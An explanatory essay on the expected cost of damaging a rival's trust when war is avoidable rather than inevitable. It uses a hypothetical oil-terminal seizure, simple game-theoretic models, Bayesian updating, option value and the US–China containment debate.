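# The expected cost of damaging trust when conflict can be avoided

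## What counts as damaging trust, and what makes a conflict avoidable?

Rivals sometimes have to choose between a useful hostile act and the good relations it would spoil. A common argument holds that the harm from spoiling them depends on whether the two sides can still avoid a fight. If they are going to fight anyway, their good relations are about to end, so the act does little additional harm. If they can still avoid the fight, the act may cause it, and then the harm from the act includes a share of the harm from the fight.

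In a hypothetical case, South's national oil company runs a terminal on the coast of its neighbour, North, which has promised to leave the terminal alone. Seizing it would give North fuel and revenue. If North's ministers know that South's army will invade in spring, the seizure brings them fuel they will badly need, and breaking the promise loses them the goodwill of a government that is about to attack them. If South's government is wary but has not decided whether to attack, it will treat the seizure as evidence of what North wants, and it may start to arm against a neighbour it would have been content to live beside. The terminal is worth about the same to North in both cases, but seizing it does North much more harm when war can still be avoided.

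*Conflict* here means a fight, such as a war or an unrestrained arms race, that leaves both sides worse off than some settlement available to them. *Trust* and *avoidability* need more careful definitions because people use each word to mean several different things.

### Trust as a belief about preferences

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines a party's trust in its rival as the extent to which it thinks the rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), a laboratory test of Kydd's model, expresses this as a probability. Game theorists call a party's hidden preferences its *type*. A benign type prefers to return cooperation and a hostile type prefers to exploit it, so if South's government thinks North is 60 per cent likely to be benign, its trust in North is 0.6. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*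 (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) instead measures mistrust, as the probability μ that the opponent is a "bad" type, one that acts aggressively whatever happens. If benign and bad are the only two types, trust and mistrust add up to one.

Kydd's definition of trust is narrower than the ordinary one because it leaves out affection and competence. A government that means well but cannot control its generals may break its agreements and still be benign in Kydd's sense.

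It also leaves out cooperation that rests on fear alone. Kydd's *International Relations Theory* assumes that states do only what they want to do anyway or what they can make each other do by threatening punishment. South has grounds for trust if North spares the terminal because it prefers a quiet border, but if North spares it because South's bombers would flatten North's refineries within the hour, South can rely on North without trusting it. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives a domestic example. Each citizen would rather leave the cost of national defence to others, so the state taxes them all, and nobody has to count on a neighbour's generosity. Where only the bombers keep the peace, it lasts as long as the threat does. South already assumes the worst about North's preferences, so a hostile act such as seizing the terminal can hardly lower its opinion further.

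### Harm without damage, and damage without harm

A trust-damaging action is one that lowers the other side's trust, whether or not anyone meant it as hostile. Many harmful acts don't lower trust. If North shuts a shared river for two months to repair a dam, South's farmers lose a harvest, but South's government learns nothing about North's preferences, because a benign North would have repaired the dam too. If South's spies find a plan in North's war ministry for occupying South's capital, South's trust may collapse even though the plan has not yet done it any harm.

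Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference exact. It weights each explanation by how likely it made what happened. Imagine a hundred neighbours that look to South just as North does. With trust at 0.6, sixty of them are benign and forty hostile. Suppose 10 per cent of the benign ones would seize the terminal, perhaps in a fuel crisis, and 40 per cent of the hostile ones would. Six benign neighbours and sixteen hostile ones would then seize it, so after a seizure South should put the chance that North is benign at 6 in 22, or about 27 per cent. If the benign neighbours had been just as likely to seize the terminal as the hostile ones, trust would have stayed at 60 per cent, however much the terminal was worth.

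The same act damages trust more when it breaks a promise. Suppose only 2 per cent of benign neighbours would seize the terminal after promising not to, while hostile ones promise as readily as benign ones and seize it as often as before. A seizure would then reduce trust to about 7 per cent. So a state can lose more trust by breaking its word over something small than by seizing something large that it never promised to leave alone. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) describes how a party can also build trust by taking risks that an untrustworthy one would be less willing to take.

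The percentages in such a sum are South's, and North may not know them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish mistrust from *misperception*, which is imperfect observation of what the adversary did, and from *misunderstanding*, which is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how much it now trusts. They give the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan when she was Speaker of the US House of Representatives. They write that most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, while China viewed it as a significant escalation. One side can therefore damage trust without seeing anything to repair.

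Observers can also easily blame the wrong act for a loss of trust. Many writers hold that NATO's enlargement after the Cold War caused the downturn in Russia's relations with the West. Marten (2020), in *NATO enlargement*, disputes this, arguing that other causes were enough to produce the downturn and that Moscow made no military response to a supposed European threat before it seized Crimea in 2014. The military record is good evidence about whether Moscow feared an attack, but weaker evidence about trust, which can fall without any troop movements.

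### Likely, avoidable, inevitable

A conflict is *avoidable* if its probability depends on what the parties do from now on. This definition concerns how much the probability can change, so an avoidable conflict may be likely or unlikely. Some invented figures for North and South illustrate this.

| War is... | Chance if North spares the terminal | Chance if North seizes it |
|---|---|---|
| impossible | 0% | 0% |
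| unlikely | 2% | 5% |
| likely but avoidable | 60% | 80% |
| inevitable | 100% | 100% |

Seizing the terminal adds expected war damage equal to the gap between the two columns multiplied by the damage a war would do. At both extremes the gap is zero, so the risk of war gives North no reason to hold back. The gap is widest on the line where war is likely but avoidable, which is where people most often talk as though nothing could be done. On these figures, a pessimist who expects war but thinks the odds can still change has far more reason for restraint than an optimist who thinks war is very unlikely.

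For North's decision, a war with a 70 per cent chance of happening whatever anyone does is no different from an inevitable one, because the seizure cannot change the odds. Even a certain war can come sooner or later and end on better or worse terms, so losing trust may still do harm even when it cannot make war more likely.

Treating a likely conflict as inevitable resembles an ancient fallacy. The Stoics believed that fate determines everything, and their critics responded with what became known as the lazy argument. In the version given in Bailly's *Stoicism*, a sick man is fated either to recover or not to recover. If he is fated to recover, he will do so whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to, the doctor cannot help, so calling one makes no difference. According to Cicero's *On Fate*, the Stoic Chrysippus replied that the recovery and the calling of the doctor may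 be fated together. Even a settled outcome can come about through what people do. A minister in North who says after the seizure that war was always coming may therefore be wrong, even if war is coming now, because it might not have come without the seizure.

Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and the alarm it caused in Sparta, "made war inevitable". Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote the line in a survey of how fear leads to wars that both sides would prefer to avoid. Alarm is a belief, and Athens could presumably have fed or calmed it by how it acted, so the parties had at least some control over this cause of the war. Modern "offensive realists", a school of international relations theory, also call war inevitable. According to Yoder and Haynes, they argue that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst, which makes war a permanent feature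 of international politics. That could be true of war in general without making any particular war certain, so a given war might still be prevented.

### Three games, and what a loss of trust does in each

The chance of a war depends partly on what each government expects the other to do, and game theory studies choices of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it, because the person may try to resist. In the tables below, each cell lists North's payoff first. An *equilibrium* (short for Nash equilibrium) is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

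The best-known game is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The numbers here come from Yoder and Haynes.

| Prisoner's dilemma | South cooperates | South defects |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **North defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

North gets one point more by defecting, whatever South does, and the same is true for South. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. In a single play, losing trust doesn't change the outcome, because both sides were going to defect anyway.

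If the payoff for mutual cooperation rises to 2 and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator falls to 1, the game becomes an *assurance game*. It is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| Assurance game | South cooperates | South defects |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **North defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

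Each side now wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect otherwise. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and a loss of trust can move the two sides from the first, which is best for both, to the second. If one government then switches back to cooperation alone, its payoff drops from 0 to −1. So a conflict can be avoidable if both sides switch together, even though neither gains by switching alone.

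The *game of chicken* takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), each player should go straight if the opponent swerves and swerve if the opponent goes straight. The prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken with one change to its payoffs, which makes the outcome ruinous when neither player gives way.

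| Game of chicken | South yields | South stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **North yields** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **North stands firm** | 2, −1 | −3, −3 |

If South becomes convinced that North will never yield, South does best to yield. North can therefore gain by frightening South, and losing South's trust can help North, contrary to the usual warning. The danger is that both governments will try this and neither will yield.

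It matters a great deal which of these tables a real rivalry resembles, and the parties themselves usually do not know. In Kydd's model, a benign state does not know whether it faces another benign state, in which case the two are in an assurance game, or a hostile one that will defect regardless. Trust is the probability the state assigns to being in the assurance game.

South can use that probability to choose the action with the higher *expected value*, which is the sum of the action's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose South is benign, has trust of 0.6, and expects a benign North to cooperate and a hostile one to defect. With the assurance payoffs, the expected value of cooperating is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8, and that of defecting is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so South cooperates. After the seizure of the terminal, trust is 0.27, and the expected values are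 about −0.2 for cooperating and 0.3 for defecting. South now defects, even though its preferences haven't changed and North may still be benign.

So far we have considered a single encounter, but neighbours meet again. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on the next round compared with this one. A government for which 10 next year is worth 9 today has a δ of 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment, saw that a game with a fixed chance of ending after each round is equivalent to one in which the players discount later payoffs at a fixed rate of interest. A low δ can thus come from impatience or from the belief that the relationship will soon be over. Even a patient government will put almost no weight on next year's trade or treaties if it is certain of war within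 the year. That alone will lead it to place little value on South's good opinion.

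## Why does the cost depend on whether conflict can be avoided?

North's ministers can estimate the expected cost of seizing the terminal if they are willing to guess six numbers. Let p₀ be the chance of war if they leave the terminal alone and p₁ the chance if they seize it. p₁ is higher than p₀ if losing trust makes South more likely to arm or strike. North loses L in a war and gains V from peace. If war comes, the terminal's fuel is worth b to North. If peace holds, the seizure leaves North worse off by v, which is the value of the trade and cooperation that South withdraws minus whatever the terminal earns.

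If North spares the terminal, its expected value is (1 − p₀)V − p₀L. If North seizes it, the expected value is (1 − p₁)(V − v) + p₁(b − L). The seizure therefore leaves North worse off on average whenever

(p₁ − p₀)(L + V) + (1 − p₁)v > p₁b

The term with L + V is the added chance of war multiplied by everything North would lose in a war, including the peace it would otherwise have had. The term with v is the cooperation lost if peace holds, and the right-hand side is the benefit of the fuel if war breaks out. When war is certain, p₀ and p₁ are both 1, so the left-hand side is zero and North gains b.

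The formula is a simple illustration and doesn't come from a published model. The example uses invented values of L = 100, V = 20, b = 10 and v = 4. It is harder to decide how much one seizure raises the chance of war. The increase can't always be ten percentage points, because a chance that is already 95 per cent can rise by only five. The example instead assumes that a seizure always multiplies the odds of war by about 1.7, which is an equal shift in log-odds. A 20 per cent chance then becomes 30 per cent.

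| Chance of war, spared → seized | Added war loss | Lost cooperation | Benefit of the fuel | Net result for North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 30% | 12.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | loss of 11.8 |
| 50% → 63% | 15.6 | 1.5 | 6.3 | loss of about 11 |
| 90% → 94% | 4.8 | 0.2 | 9.4 | gain of about 4 |
| 100% → 100% | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | gain of 10 |

On these assumptions, seizing the terminal is worthwhile only if war is already about 81 per cent likely. A government that thinks war is 75 per cent likely should still not seize it.

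The added war loss peaks in the middle of the table because multiplying the odds by a constant produces an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. This curve is an assumption, and real rivalries need not follow it. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that can buy off rebels. Up to a point, the government pays enough to guarantee peace. Beyond that point, a small rise in uncertainty can sharply reduce the chance of peace. In a rivalry like that, the curve may become steep as soon as war is possible.

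### The argument and its converse in the debate over China

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had served in the Pentagon under President Clinton, made a version of this argument about China. Nye (1998) wrote in *As China Rises, Must Others Bow?* that if the United States treated China as an enemy, it would guarantee itself an enemy, while engagement offered at least a reasonable prospect of friendship. He thought it would be a tragic mistake to throw that prospect away through "a misguided belief in the inevitability of conflict".

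The word "guarantee" amounts to setting p₁ at 1. If the chance of conflict is otherwise even, the invented figures give a loss of 50, and almost no benefit could justify the hostile policy. The policy would be more open to debate if the claim were only that hostility would make an enemy somewhat more likely. Nye did not object to every unfriendly act. He supported keeping about 100,000 American troops in the region, and he thought engagement was compatible with Clinton's decision to send two aircraft carriers near Taiwan in 1996.

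John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argues the converse. In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), he claims that a cold war between the United States and China was inevitable once China grew wealthy, so the United States should have slowed China's growth while it could. In his view, it should have ended China's favourable trade terms after the Cold War and restricted exports of advanced technology, even at some cost to itself. He barely considers the ill will this would have caused in Beijing, as one would expect if the rivalry was coming anyway.

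But Mearsheimer is certain only of the rivalry. He describes a shooting war as more likely than it was between the United States and the Soviet Union, which is still well short of certain. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly predicts fierce competition that neither country will be able to avoid, but mentions wars only as a possibility, even though the heading above this prediction is about the inevitability of conflict. Most of the damage in L would come from a war. Even if nothing could have prevented the rivalry, a hostile act could still make war more likely, and the expected cost should include that added risk. Mearsheimer also believes that a poorer China would have been too weak to seek dominance in Asia. That is an argument for deterrence, and it could justify a hard line even if conflict were avoidable.

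### When nobody knows whether the conflict is avoidable

In *Clash of the Titans* (Brzezinski and Mearsheimer, 2005), Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's former national security adviser, debated Mearsheimer on whether China and the United States were bound to fight. Brzezinski considered conflict "not inevitable or even likely". A minister who has to act while experts disagree needs a way to weigh both views.

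Suppose North's ministers think that either war is avoidable, in which case the seizure would raise its chance from 20 to 30 per cent, or South has already decided to invade. In the table, the seizure leaves North 11.8 worse off if war is avoidable and 10 better off if war is certain. If q is the ministers' credence that war is avoidable, the seizure improves North's expected outcome only when 10(1 − q) is greater than 11.8q, or when q is below about 46 per cent. So they should be at least about 54 per cent sure that South has already decided to invade before they act.

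The threshold depends heavily on how bad the war would be. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, the seizure would be worthwhile only if q were below about 9 per cent, so the ministers would have to be about 91 per cent sure that war was coming whatever they did.

A single forecast may not show whether war is inevitable or only likely. For example, a minister might think there is an even chance that war is inevitable, and otherwise put its probability at 20 per cent. Her overall chance of war is 60 per cent, half of 20 plus half of 100. A colleague may also put it at 60 per cent, but think that South's cabinet is still wavering and that the seizure would raise the figure to 72. The seizure has an expected loss of 0.9 on her view, which is close to breaking even, and 8.3 on his. An intelligence report that gave only the 60 per cent figure would omit what they most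 need to know, which is whether war can still be avoided.

A parable on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias describes seven hikers with various grudges who are looking for a place to camp. One of them notices a pile of rocks of the right size for crushing skulls. He reasons that there is going to be violence, so he might as well start it and win. The post accepts that he would be right to hit first if everyone expected a fight to the death. But it argues that he should ask how sure he is before attacking, because if he is wrong that a war is likely soon, he could cause "vast needless destruction".

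The post also says that people are especially tempted to see conflict as inevitable when they think about the distant future, because they then think in sharp categories of us and them. This is plausible, but the post cites no evidence for it. A more ordinary reason to discount claims of inevitability is that the people making them may have an interest in being believed. Daniel Larison, a critic of American foreign policy, complains in *Rivalry Is a (Bad) Choice* (2023) that calling a rivalry inevitable makes it much easier to win support for hardline policies and relieves their supporters of responsibility for the results. He was attacking an article that warned against détente with China. If the minister who wants the terminal is also the one who says war is certain, he may be right, but his colleagues should ask for other evidence before their credence drops below 46 per cent.

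### Waiting for better evidence

So far, we have assumed that the ministers must make a final choice now. Usually they can also wait, which may be quite valuable if evidence is still coming in.

Suppose their credence that war is avoidable is 40 per cent, a little below the threshold. Seizing the terminal now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 11.8, or about 1.3 on average, a modest gain. Now suppose that by autumn they will know whether South has decided to invade. If they wait, they will seize the terminal only if war is certain, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4.7 more than acting now. Even if the evidence points the right way only four times in five, waiting is worth about 3.9, compared with 1.3 for seizing the terminal now.

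Economists call this gain *option value*, or *quasi-option value*. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, credits the idea to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. In its standard example, a planner who clears a forest can't bring it back after learning that it held valuable genetic material, but a planner who keeps the forest can still clear it after learning that it held little of value. The same reasoning applies to good relations if North can seize the terminal next year but can't easily win back the trust it loses by seizing it today.

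The general result appears in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Fisher takes two periods and a tract of land, assumes that development is irreversible, and lets the planner learn its true costs and benefits at the start of the second period. He then compares a planner who will choose with that knowledge against one who fixes the second-period choice in advance, going by averages. If B is the payoff in the second period, the difference between them is

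option value = E[max B] − max E[B]

where E means the average over what the planner might learn, and max means the best available choice. The first term is what the planner gets by learning first and then choosing, and the other is what the planner gets by choosing first. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The result holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Fisher also shows that it matches the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck derived for a firm deciding whether to build a factory.

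The mathematics is not specific to forests or factories. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that Arrow and Fisher thought the idea might apply outside environmental economics, wherever uncertainty, information and irreversibility affect a decision. In *Energy Real Options as a Predictor of War*, Gauthier, Chevallier and colleagues (2025) model wars as investment decisions, with one model for pre-emption and another for building up reserves, and find that including energy prices improves forecasts of war since 1925. Their models cover war itself, so applying the same reasoning to an act that only damages relations is an analogy, though the two decisions have a similar structure.

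Waiting has no such value if the ministers learn nothing by it. If South's cabinet can hide its decision until the tanks move, North will know no more in autumn than it does now. The political scientist David Edelstein says that states facing a rising rival have "now-or-later dilemmas". In the 1920s Britain had to decide whether to constrain Germany at once or later, and according to Edelstein (2017), it was too preoccupied with short-term economic problems to address the potential long-term threat. Delaying for that reason may keep a choice open, but it produces useful evidence only if someone is looking for it.

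Delay can also reduce the terminal's value. In North's case, with 40 per cent credence that war is avoidable, waiting for full information is better unless it destroys nearly four-fifths of that value. If that credence were only 10 per cent, acting now would be worth 7.8 and waiting 9, so a delay that destroyed more than about 13 per cent of the terminal's value would be a mistake. Ministers who are closer to certainty have less to learn by waiting, so they should accept less delay.

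The prospect of learning more later does not always call for more caution today. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences seems to have this effect whatever form the evidence takes. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when development comes in degrees. This matters here because hostile acts usually come in degrees too. North could inspect the terminal, tax it or take half its output, and a simple choice between seizing and sparing it leaves out these options.

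Cases are hardest when waiting is itself irreversible. The OECD chapter discusses climate policy, where a government that delays may avoid spending money it could never recover, but warming continues in the meantime. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points favour early action.

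The debate over China centers on the same issue. Nye (1998), in *The Case Against Containment*, argued that containment would probably be irreversible, whereas Washington could reverse engagement if China changed for the worse. This is an option-value argument, though Nye doesn't call it that. Mearsheimer's essay is in effect a reply. Washington did drop engagement in 2017, but by then China had become rich and strong, and Mearsheimer thinks it was too late to do much about that. So the United States could reverse the policy but not the growth that had taken place under it. Nye had an answer to this, since he wanted the alliance with Japan in place first, and he later described the arrangement as an insurance policy. Option value can't settle whether the insurance was large enough, because that depends on military power.

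The benefit of this refinement is also likely to be limited. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. Similarly, North's ministers would probably gain more from a better estimate of how much the seizure would change the chance of war than from a more exact theory of when to wait.

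### Trust during a war that was coming anyway

The bottom row of the table gives North the full benefit of the fuel because it assumes that trust is worthless once war is certain. Immanuel Kant, however, held in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that "some confidence in the character of the enemy" must survive even during a war, because without it the two sides could never conclude a peace and the fighting would become a war of extermination. He therefore wanted to forbid assassination, poisoning, incitement to treason and the breach of surrender agreements. He also expected states to keep using such methods after the war ended.

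In a standard model of war, two states can either divide a territory or fight for all of it (Slantchev, 2014, *National Security Strategy*). Since both lose something by fighting, some division always leaves both better off than a war would, even when one side is certain to win. If the winner's losses from conquest would be worth a fifth of the territory, it should prefer any deal that leaves it more than four-fifths, so the loser can hope to keep something in return for giving up early. But the loser may have to disarm before it finds out whether the winner will keep to the deal. If it thinks the winner would rather exploit its surrender than honour the deal, it may fight on, and both sides then suffer losses they could have avoided.

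Seizing the terminal can cancel its own gain by making an early settlement less likely. Suppose an early settlement would save North 40 of the 100 that the war would cost, and the seizure lowers the chance of such a settlement by 25 percentage points. The expected loss is 10, which equals the value of the fuel. The seizure can do as much harm by bringing forward a war that is certain to happen. If the war comes a year earlier and North's discount factor is 0.9, its cost in today's terms rises from 90 to 100. That increase also cancels the gain, even without counting the lost year of peace.

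This objection weakens the original argument more for some acts than for others. If South knows that North expects an invasion, it will learn little about North from the seizure of an oil terminal, because a benign neighbour would probably take the fuel too. South would learn more if North shot soldiers who had surrendered, because a benign state would be much less likely to do that. Trust also matters little in some wars, because one side means to conquer the other completely or can enforce the terms by occupying a province. So a state facing a certain war can seize useful things with fairly little damage to trust, but it should be much more careful about breaking the kinds of promises that allow wars to end.

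### Conflicts that were never likely

Damage to trust can also add little to the expected harm from war when war is already very unlikely. In a 2025 essay for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), Lake and Wan note that war looked common when scholars studied mainly the wars that had happened, but turned out to be rare once they counted every pair of states that could have fought. Most pairs, including some with real conflicts of interest, did not go to war. A guest on The Not Unreasonable Podcast gives the United States and Canada as an example of "positive peace", in which neither country arms its border against an invasion by the other. A broken trade agreement between such neighbours may do real harm, but it is very unlikely to lead to war.

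If the seizure raises the chance of war from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent, the expected loss from war rises by only 0.8 on the earlier figures. North still loses 4.6 overall, nearly all of it from lost cooperation. For close trading partners, v might be far more than 4, so they can have excellent reasons unrelated to war to treat each other well.

On the same figures, whether North gains or loses depends on whether the seizure can change the chance of a fight. If a third country will decide whether North and South fight, and the chance is fixed at 70 per cent, North gains 5.8 by seizing the terminal. If the chance is 70 per cent because South is still deciding, North loses about 5 by seizing it.

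Even when war is unlikely, a small rise in its probability can add a large expected loss if the war would be bad enough. Suppose the two neighbours have nuclear weapons and L is 10,000. The rise from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent now adds an expected loss of about 70, seven times what the terminal would be worth to North if war were certain.

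## How can lost trust turn an avoidable conflict into a real one?

North's ministers had to guess how far a seizure would raise the chance of war. The theory of the *security dilemma* explains why the chance would rise even if South's government has no hostile aims toward North, and why it can rise sharply in one case and not at all in another.

A security dilemma exists when the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side feel less safe. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950, describing states that arm because they fear attack and so frighten their neighbours into arming too. A year later, the historian Herbert Butterfield added that each side feels its own fear vividly but can hardly believe the other side is afraid, because it knows its own intentions are harmless. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit these two writers with starting the modern study of the problem,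 though three centuries earlier Thomas Hobbes had listed "diffidence", meaning distrust, among the main causes of quarrel.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with an armed homeowner who comes downstairs at night and finds an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because the other might, and each can see that the other has the same reason to shoot. The homeowner may shoot because he thinks the burglar is afraid, or because he thinks the burglar believes the homeowner is afraid, even if he doesn't think the burglar is a murderer.

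In the 1970s Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued that how dangerous such fears are depends on whether weapons and geography favour attack or defence, and on how each side reads the other's intentions. He described *spirals*, in which each side escalates in response to the other's last step. Europe before 1914 is a classic example. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War broke out, later wrote that each side had taken the other's arms purchases as hostile, which fed an arms race and a web of alliances. Jervis attributed many spirals to errors of judgement, but in later formal models two well-meaning governments can end up fighting even if neither makes an error.

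### The mistrust threshold

Acemoglu and Wolitzky set out a simple version of these models, building on Kydd's. Two states choose at the same moment whether to hold back or to strike, where "strike" can stand for any aggressive policy. Each state is either bad, in which case it strikes whatever happens, or benign (they say "normal"). For a benign state, peace is worth 1 and mutual hostility is worth 0. If it strikes while the other holds back, it gets g, the first-strike advantage. If it holds back while the other strikes, it loses l. Since g is less than 1 and l is more than 0, two benign states are in an assurance game. With g = 0.5 and l = 1, they face these payoffs, with North's first:

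| | South holds back | South strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
| **North strikes** | 0.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

As before, μ is South's mistrust, the probability that North is bad. Suppose South expects a benign North to hold back. By holding back too, South gets 1 with probability 1 − μ and −l with probability μ. By striking, it gets g with probability 1 − μ and 0 with probability μ. Holding back is at least as good if

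(1 − μ) − μl ≥ (1 − μ)g

which rearranges to

μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or one third.

| South's mistrust | Value of holding back | Value of striking | Is peace possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | yes |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | no |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | no |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 | no |

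The effect of a 0.10 rise in mistrust depends on where it starts. Peace is still possible after a rise from 0.20 to 0.30, but not after a rise from 0.30 to 0.40. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 changes nothing, because South was going to strike anyway.

The model can also be used to calculate the loss from damaged trust. If North is benign and its mistrust of South is 0.20, it expects a payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 while benign states hold back. Once South's mistrust passes one third, South will strike whether it is benign or bad, so North strikes too and gets 0. The chance of conflict, as North sees it, rises from 20 per cent to 100 per cent. An act that adds 0.10 to South's mistrust therefore lowers North's expected payoff by 0.6 if it pushes that mistrust past one third, and otherwise need not lower it at all.

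The jump is this abrupt only because both sides know g and l exactly. A real government has at best a rough idea of how much mistrust its neighbour will tolerate. If North thinks South's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5, a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 has a one-in-three chance of crossing it, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 still has none. The chance of conflict then climbs through the middle range and is flat on either side, which gives some support for the S-shaped curve assumed for the oil terminal.

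Peace needs trust on both sides. Even if South is certain that North is benign, North's mistrust of South may exceed one third. North will then strike out of fear, and South, knowing this, will strike too. (Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each side knows how much the other mistrusts it.) So a government can earn its neighbour's complete trust and still end up in a conflict because it mistrusts that neighbour. A seizure can't then make conflict more likely. In the model, the ministers in North who trust South least are right to see the least reason for restraint, but only because their own mistrust has already ruled out peace.

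Low mistrust does not guarantee peace either. As in any assurance game, mutual hostility remains a second equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which one the two sides will reach. A hostile act can therefore also do harm by changing what each side expects to happen. If South had expected North to make a seizure in a fuel crisis, it might think no worse of North's preferences afterward, but both governments might still conclude that everyone now expects a fight.

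The threshold depends on the payoffs. If striking first is worth almost as much as peace, with g at 0.9, the threshold falls from one third to about 9 per cent. If instead the loss from holding back under attack, l, is four times as large, it falls to about 11 per cent. Neighbours whose air forces could destroy each other on the ground in a morning may therefore be unable to tolerate a level of suspicion that two states separated by an ocean could. A more valuable peace raises the threshold, because g and l are measured relative to the gap between peace and mutual hostility. If trade doubled that gap and changed nothing else, g would fall to 0.25 and l to 0.5, and peace could survive mistrust of up to 60 per cent.

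### How one act can cross the threshold

Suppose bad states always commit a certain act, benign states commit it one time in four, and South's mistrust starts at 0.2. Out of a hundred neighbours that look alike to South, twenty are bad, and all of them commit the act. Eighty are benign, and twenty of those commit it. Half of the forty offenders are bad, so by Bayes' rule South's mistrust after the act is 0.5. That is well above one third, so South strikes. Twenty benign neighbours that had innocent or at least limited reasons for the act therefore end up in a conflict that neither side wanted.

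The same act does much less harm when South starts out more trusting. From 0.05, mistrust rises only to about 0.17, and peace is still possible. A second act of the same kind would raise it to about 0.46, if South treats that act as fresh evidence. With these numbers, a single act can end the possibility of peace if mistrust starts between one ninth and one third. A state trusted enough to start below one ninth can get away with one hostile act and wrongly conclude from the calm that follows that such acts do little harm.

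If half of all benign states would commit the act, mistrust rises from 0.2 to exactly one third, and peace is just possible. A seizure is therefore less dangerous during a fuel shortage that South can see than in a year of plenty.

### When one side moves first

Often one state moves first and the other sees something of what it did, though perhaps not accurately. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's second version, the side that moves second always recognises a strike, but it mistakes restraint for a strike with probability π. If π is one in four, an apparent strike raises its mistrust from 0.2 to 0.5, by the same calculation as above, but this time the benign states that seemed to strike did nothing hostile.

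Let North move first, and let South answer whatever it thinks it sees in kind. If North strikes, South strikes back and North gets 0, so North never collects the first-strike advantage. If North holds back, South sees this correctly with probability 1 − π, and North then gets 1 from a benign South and −l from a bad one. With probability π South misreads the restraint and strikes, and North gets −l. Holding back is worthwhile if

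(1 − π)[(1 − μ) − μl] − πl ≥ 0

where μ is now North's mistrust of South. This gives a new threshold:

μ ≤ (1 − π(1 + l)) / (1 − π(1 + l) + l)

| Chance that South misreads restraint | Most mistrust at which North will hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 |

The threshold is higher than in the simultaneous game as long as π is below g/(1 + l), which is one in four here. When misreading is rare, the chance to go first discourages North from attacking, because North knows that South will see a strike and answer it. If North's mistrust is below the new threshold, the second equilibrium, in which both sides strike from fear, also disappears, because North can visibly hold back and expect a benign South to follow.

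Two benign states can still fight by accident. If mistrust is 0.2 on both sides and South misreads one restrained act in ten, they will fight one time in ten. Yet a government that sees very badly may be safer than one that sees fairly well. If South knew that it misread more than half of all friendly acts, an apparent strike would be such weak evidence that South could reasonably ignore it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with emphasising that moderately informative signals can be the worst kind.

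Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that misreading is more likely between societies with little shared history or culture, and when actions are hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations. States also overhear messages meant for someone else. In the late 2000s, some Croatian villages could pick up Serbian radio stations, whose nationalist programmes were meant for listeners in Serbia. In a study that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, the economist Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that these villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serbian graffiti.

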